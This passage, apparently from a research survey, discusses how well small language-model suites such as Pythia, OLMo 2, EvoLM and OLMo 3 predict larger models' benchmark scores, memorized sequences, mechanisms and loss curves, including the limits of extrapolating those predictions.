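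In the DataDecide models, the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models' scores correctly predicted the better corpus. Signal or noise alone explained little of it. For predictions of OLMo 2 13B's scores on 30 tasks, noise explained about 43% of the variation in error.

The noise measure is useful for suites with only one run per size. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more 1B models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more score variation between these runs also had more variation between the last checkpoints of a single run. Researchers can therefore use existing checkpoints to identify benchmarks likely to be sensitive to the seed, but not to measure exactly how much scores vary between seeds.

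Heineman and colleagues report that predictions improve when researchers average checkpoints, drop noisy parts of a test, and use measures such as perplexity instead of accuracy. These changes should help with the erratic tasks in the 2025 survey by Lourie and colleagues. They can't remove a real change of direction in a trend, such as when larger models are more likely to complete a familiar quotation that they should have altered.

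### Which passages a larger model will memorize

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether smaller Pythia models can be used to predict which individual sequences the 12B will memorize. They used the same 32-token test as the original Pythia paper. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized sequences that the 12B also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12B's memorized sequences that the smaller model also memorized. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

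| Model | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorized, relative to the 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.72 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.90 |

If the 12B model memorizes 1,000 sequences, the 1.4B model memorizes about 598, of which 554 are among the 12B's 1,000. Using the 1.4B's memorized sequences to predict the 12B's therefore gives only 44 false positives but misses 446 sequences.

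Recall matters more than precision because the developer wants to know whether the large model will repeat private records. A false alarm makes the developer abandon or change a cheap small run that was in fact safe, while a missed sequence can lead to an expensive model that leaks someone's data. A small model memorizing a record is a reliable sign that the large one will too, but the large one may well also memorize records that the small one didn't.

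It is much easier to predict how many sequences a larger model memorizes than which ones. A power law drawn through the 70M and 1.4B models, using non-embedding parameter counts, overestimates the 12B model's total by only about 6%. But the 1.4B model misses almost half of the specific sequences that the 12B model memorizes.

Early checkpoints of the 12B itself predict no better. After 58% of its training, the 12B had memorized 71% of the sequences it would memorize by the end. Training the 6.9B to completion takes about the same compute and gives 80% recall. The comparison is rough because the checkpoint results cover only the first 23 million of the 146 million training sequences. But Biderman and colleagues found that once the budget reaches about a tenth of the 12B's compute, the smallest model trained with that budget is the best predictor. They advise putting sensitive text early in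 the small model's training, so that the model is sure to see it.

Memorization is easier to predict once the large model exists. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a separate network could identify memorized tokens with about 80% accuracy from a model's last-layer activations and statistics such as its uncertainty. This method worked better for larger models, but developers can't use it before training the model.

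### Predicting a mechanism

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form is the closest thing to a tested prediction about a mechanism. It worked well on models left out of the fit, but it assumes that the heads will form and predicts only the timing.

The studies of circuits in Pythia provide weaker evidence that trends in smaller models predict what happens in larger ones. The researchers examined every size they compared before describing the trend, so they never made a prediction that could fail. Gupta and colleagues, for example, found that self-repair shrinks with size after measuring it at each size. They measured it in the OPT family only up to 6.7 billion parameters, so the larger OPT models would allow a proper test. A researcher could use the smaller models to predict how much damage removing a given contribution will do in the 13B and 30B models, and which heads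 will respond, then measure both.

A correct prediction of the score would not answer the second question, because different components can produce the same score. For the same reason, the successful benchmark predictions for OLMo 2 don't show that its large models reach their answers the same way the small ones do.

### Thresholds just beyond the suite

OLMo 2 also shows how the format of a question can create a threshold. In the benchmark predictions above, Bhagia and colleagues scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave to its full text. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options and the model must reply with a letter. Small models score at chance in this format, so their results show no trend to extend to larger models.

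In the letter format, the 7B's accuracy rose abruptly at about step 70,000 and the 13B's at about step 20,000. For each model, the rise came at the same time on every task. By then, each model had used about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² operations, six to seven times as many as the longest of the 16 small runs. The two totals may be close by coincidence, since there are only two models and the steps are approximate. The researchers predicted final MMLU accuracy in this format to within half a point, but to do so they needed the large models' own checkpoints, from up to about halfway through the 7B's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B's.

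A researcher with only the small models would have predicted MMLU accuracy almost perfectly in one format but had no basis for predicting it in the other. OLMo 2's country comparisons pose the same problem, since nothing in the 1B and 7B results suggests that the 13B model will use the true areas. More sensitive scores can help, but no measurement on small models can rule out a behavior that appears only in larger ones.

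### How far a curve can be extended

Even a smooth trend without thresholds becomes less reliable with distance. Suppose two curves describe how loss falls as models grow, where N is size as a multiple of the smallest model:

- curve A: L = 2.0 + 1.0/N^0.30
- curve B: L = 1.5 + 1.5/N^0.176

| Size | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.2 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 1.94 |

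Across the first tenfold range of sizes, ordinary variation between runs could easily hide the difference between the curves. At a thousand times the smallest size, they differ by almost 0.2, mainly because they have different constant terms (2.0 and 1.5), which results from small models barely constrain.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found this in real networks. They fitted separate curves to independent sets of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their constants varied widely. They also compared two places to put the normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations. In the extrapolated curves, the design that did worse at every tested size eventually came out ahead if they assumed each design could have its own constant, but never if both had to share one.

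Extrapolation also depends on tuning. With 4 or 16 training configurations per size, there was too little data to fit a reliable curve. With 256, a curve fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million. Pythia has one configuration per size, so an irregular trend among its smallest models may come from poor tuning. Even a clean trend may not hold far beyond 12 billion parameters.

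### More than a difference in scale

Frontier models, the most capable ones available, differ from most suites in at least four ways:

- More compute: Pythia-12B took about 2 × 10²² operations. OLMo 2 32B took nearly 60 times as many, and developers of frontier models rarely publish their figures.
- Mixture-of-experts layers: these give a network two sizes, its total parameters and those active for each token. A trend measured on dense models doesn't show which of them to use.
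- Staged data: developers change the training text partway through, often towards mathematics, code or long documents.
- Reinforcement learning: the model produces whole answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

K2 Horizon, with models of up to 375 billion parameters, includes the first three but covers many of its size comparisons only loosely. Most other suites consist of dense models trained on one mixture of text.

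More compute is a difference in scale, so the second premise still holds, although a threshold becomes more likely. The other three differences violate the premise. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to experiments that keep the data fixed, and the predictions for OLMo 2 stop at the end of the first stage, before the data changes. Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of ordinary text. A model could get better at solving problems while its loss on web pages stays the same or rises, and a trend plotted against that loss would not show the improvement.

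### Extending the grid to later training

Researchers can test some of these differences directly with suites that include later stages of training. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters through four stages: pretraining, continued pretraining on text from a particular field, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. They released the models, the data for every stage and the training code, so other researchers can keep one stage fixed and vary another, for example by comparing the effects of the same reinforcement learning after short and long pretraining.

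Qi and colleagues found diminishing returns from very long pretraining and from very long training afterwards. Continued pretraining was an important link between the two stages, but models could forget earlier material during it unless developers took steps to prevent this. The finding about long pretraining fits the decline that Springer and colleagues saw after fine-tuning OLMo-1B. Predicting where returns would diminish for a larger model requires knowing how that point changes with size, which Qi and colleagues can't establish from only two sizes.

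OLMo 3 adds training stages at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its base model trains first on general text, then on material for reasoning, then on long documents. The family also includes three variants: Instruct, Think and RL Zero. A researcher could track one measurement through the stages to check whether an effect found in ordinary pretraining persists in the later ones.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues have begun comparing Pythia with the first training stage of OLMo 3 7B. One result carried over well to OLMo 3. By the end of this training, both gave correct word forms about 30 to 35 times the probability of incorrect ones, although OLMo 3 had seen far more text.

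Another change came at very different token counts in Pythia and OLMo 3. The researchers measured how similar each word's internal representation was to its final state in the same run. This similarity levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in OLMo 3, so a prediction based on Pythia's token count would have been too early by a factor of 20. Both points come about a third of the way through their runs. The match may arise because of the learning-rate schedule, or because the measure compares every checkpoint with the end of its own run. Comparing OLMo 3's first-stage checkpoints with the end of its third stage would show whether the representations had settled or the new data in later stages changed them again.
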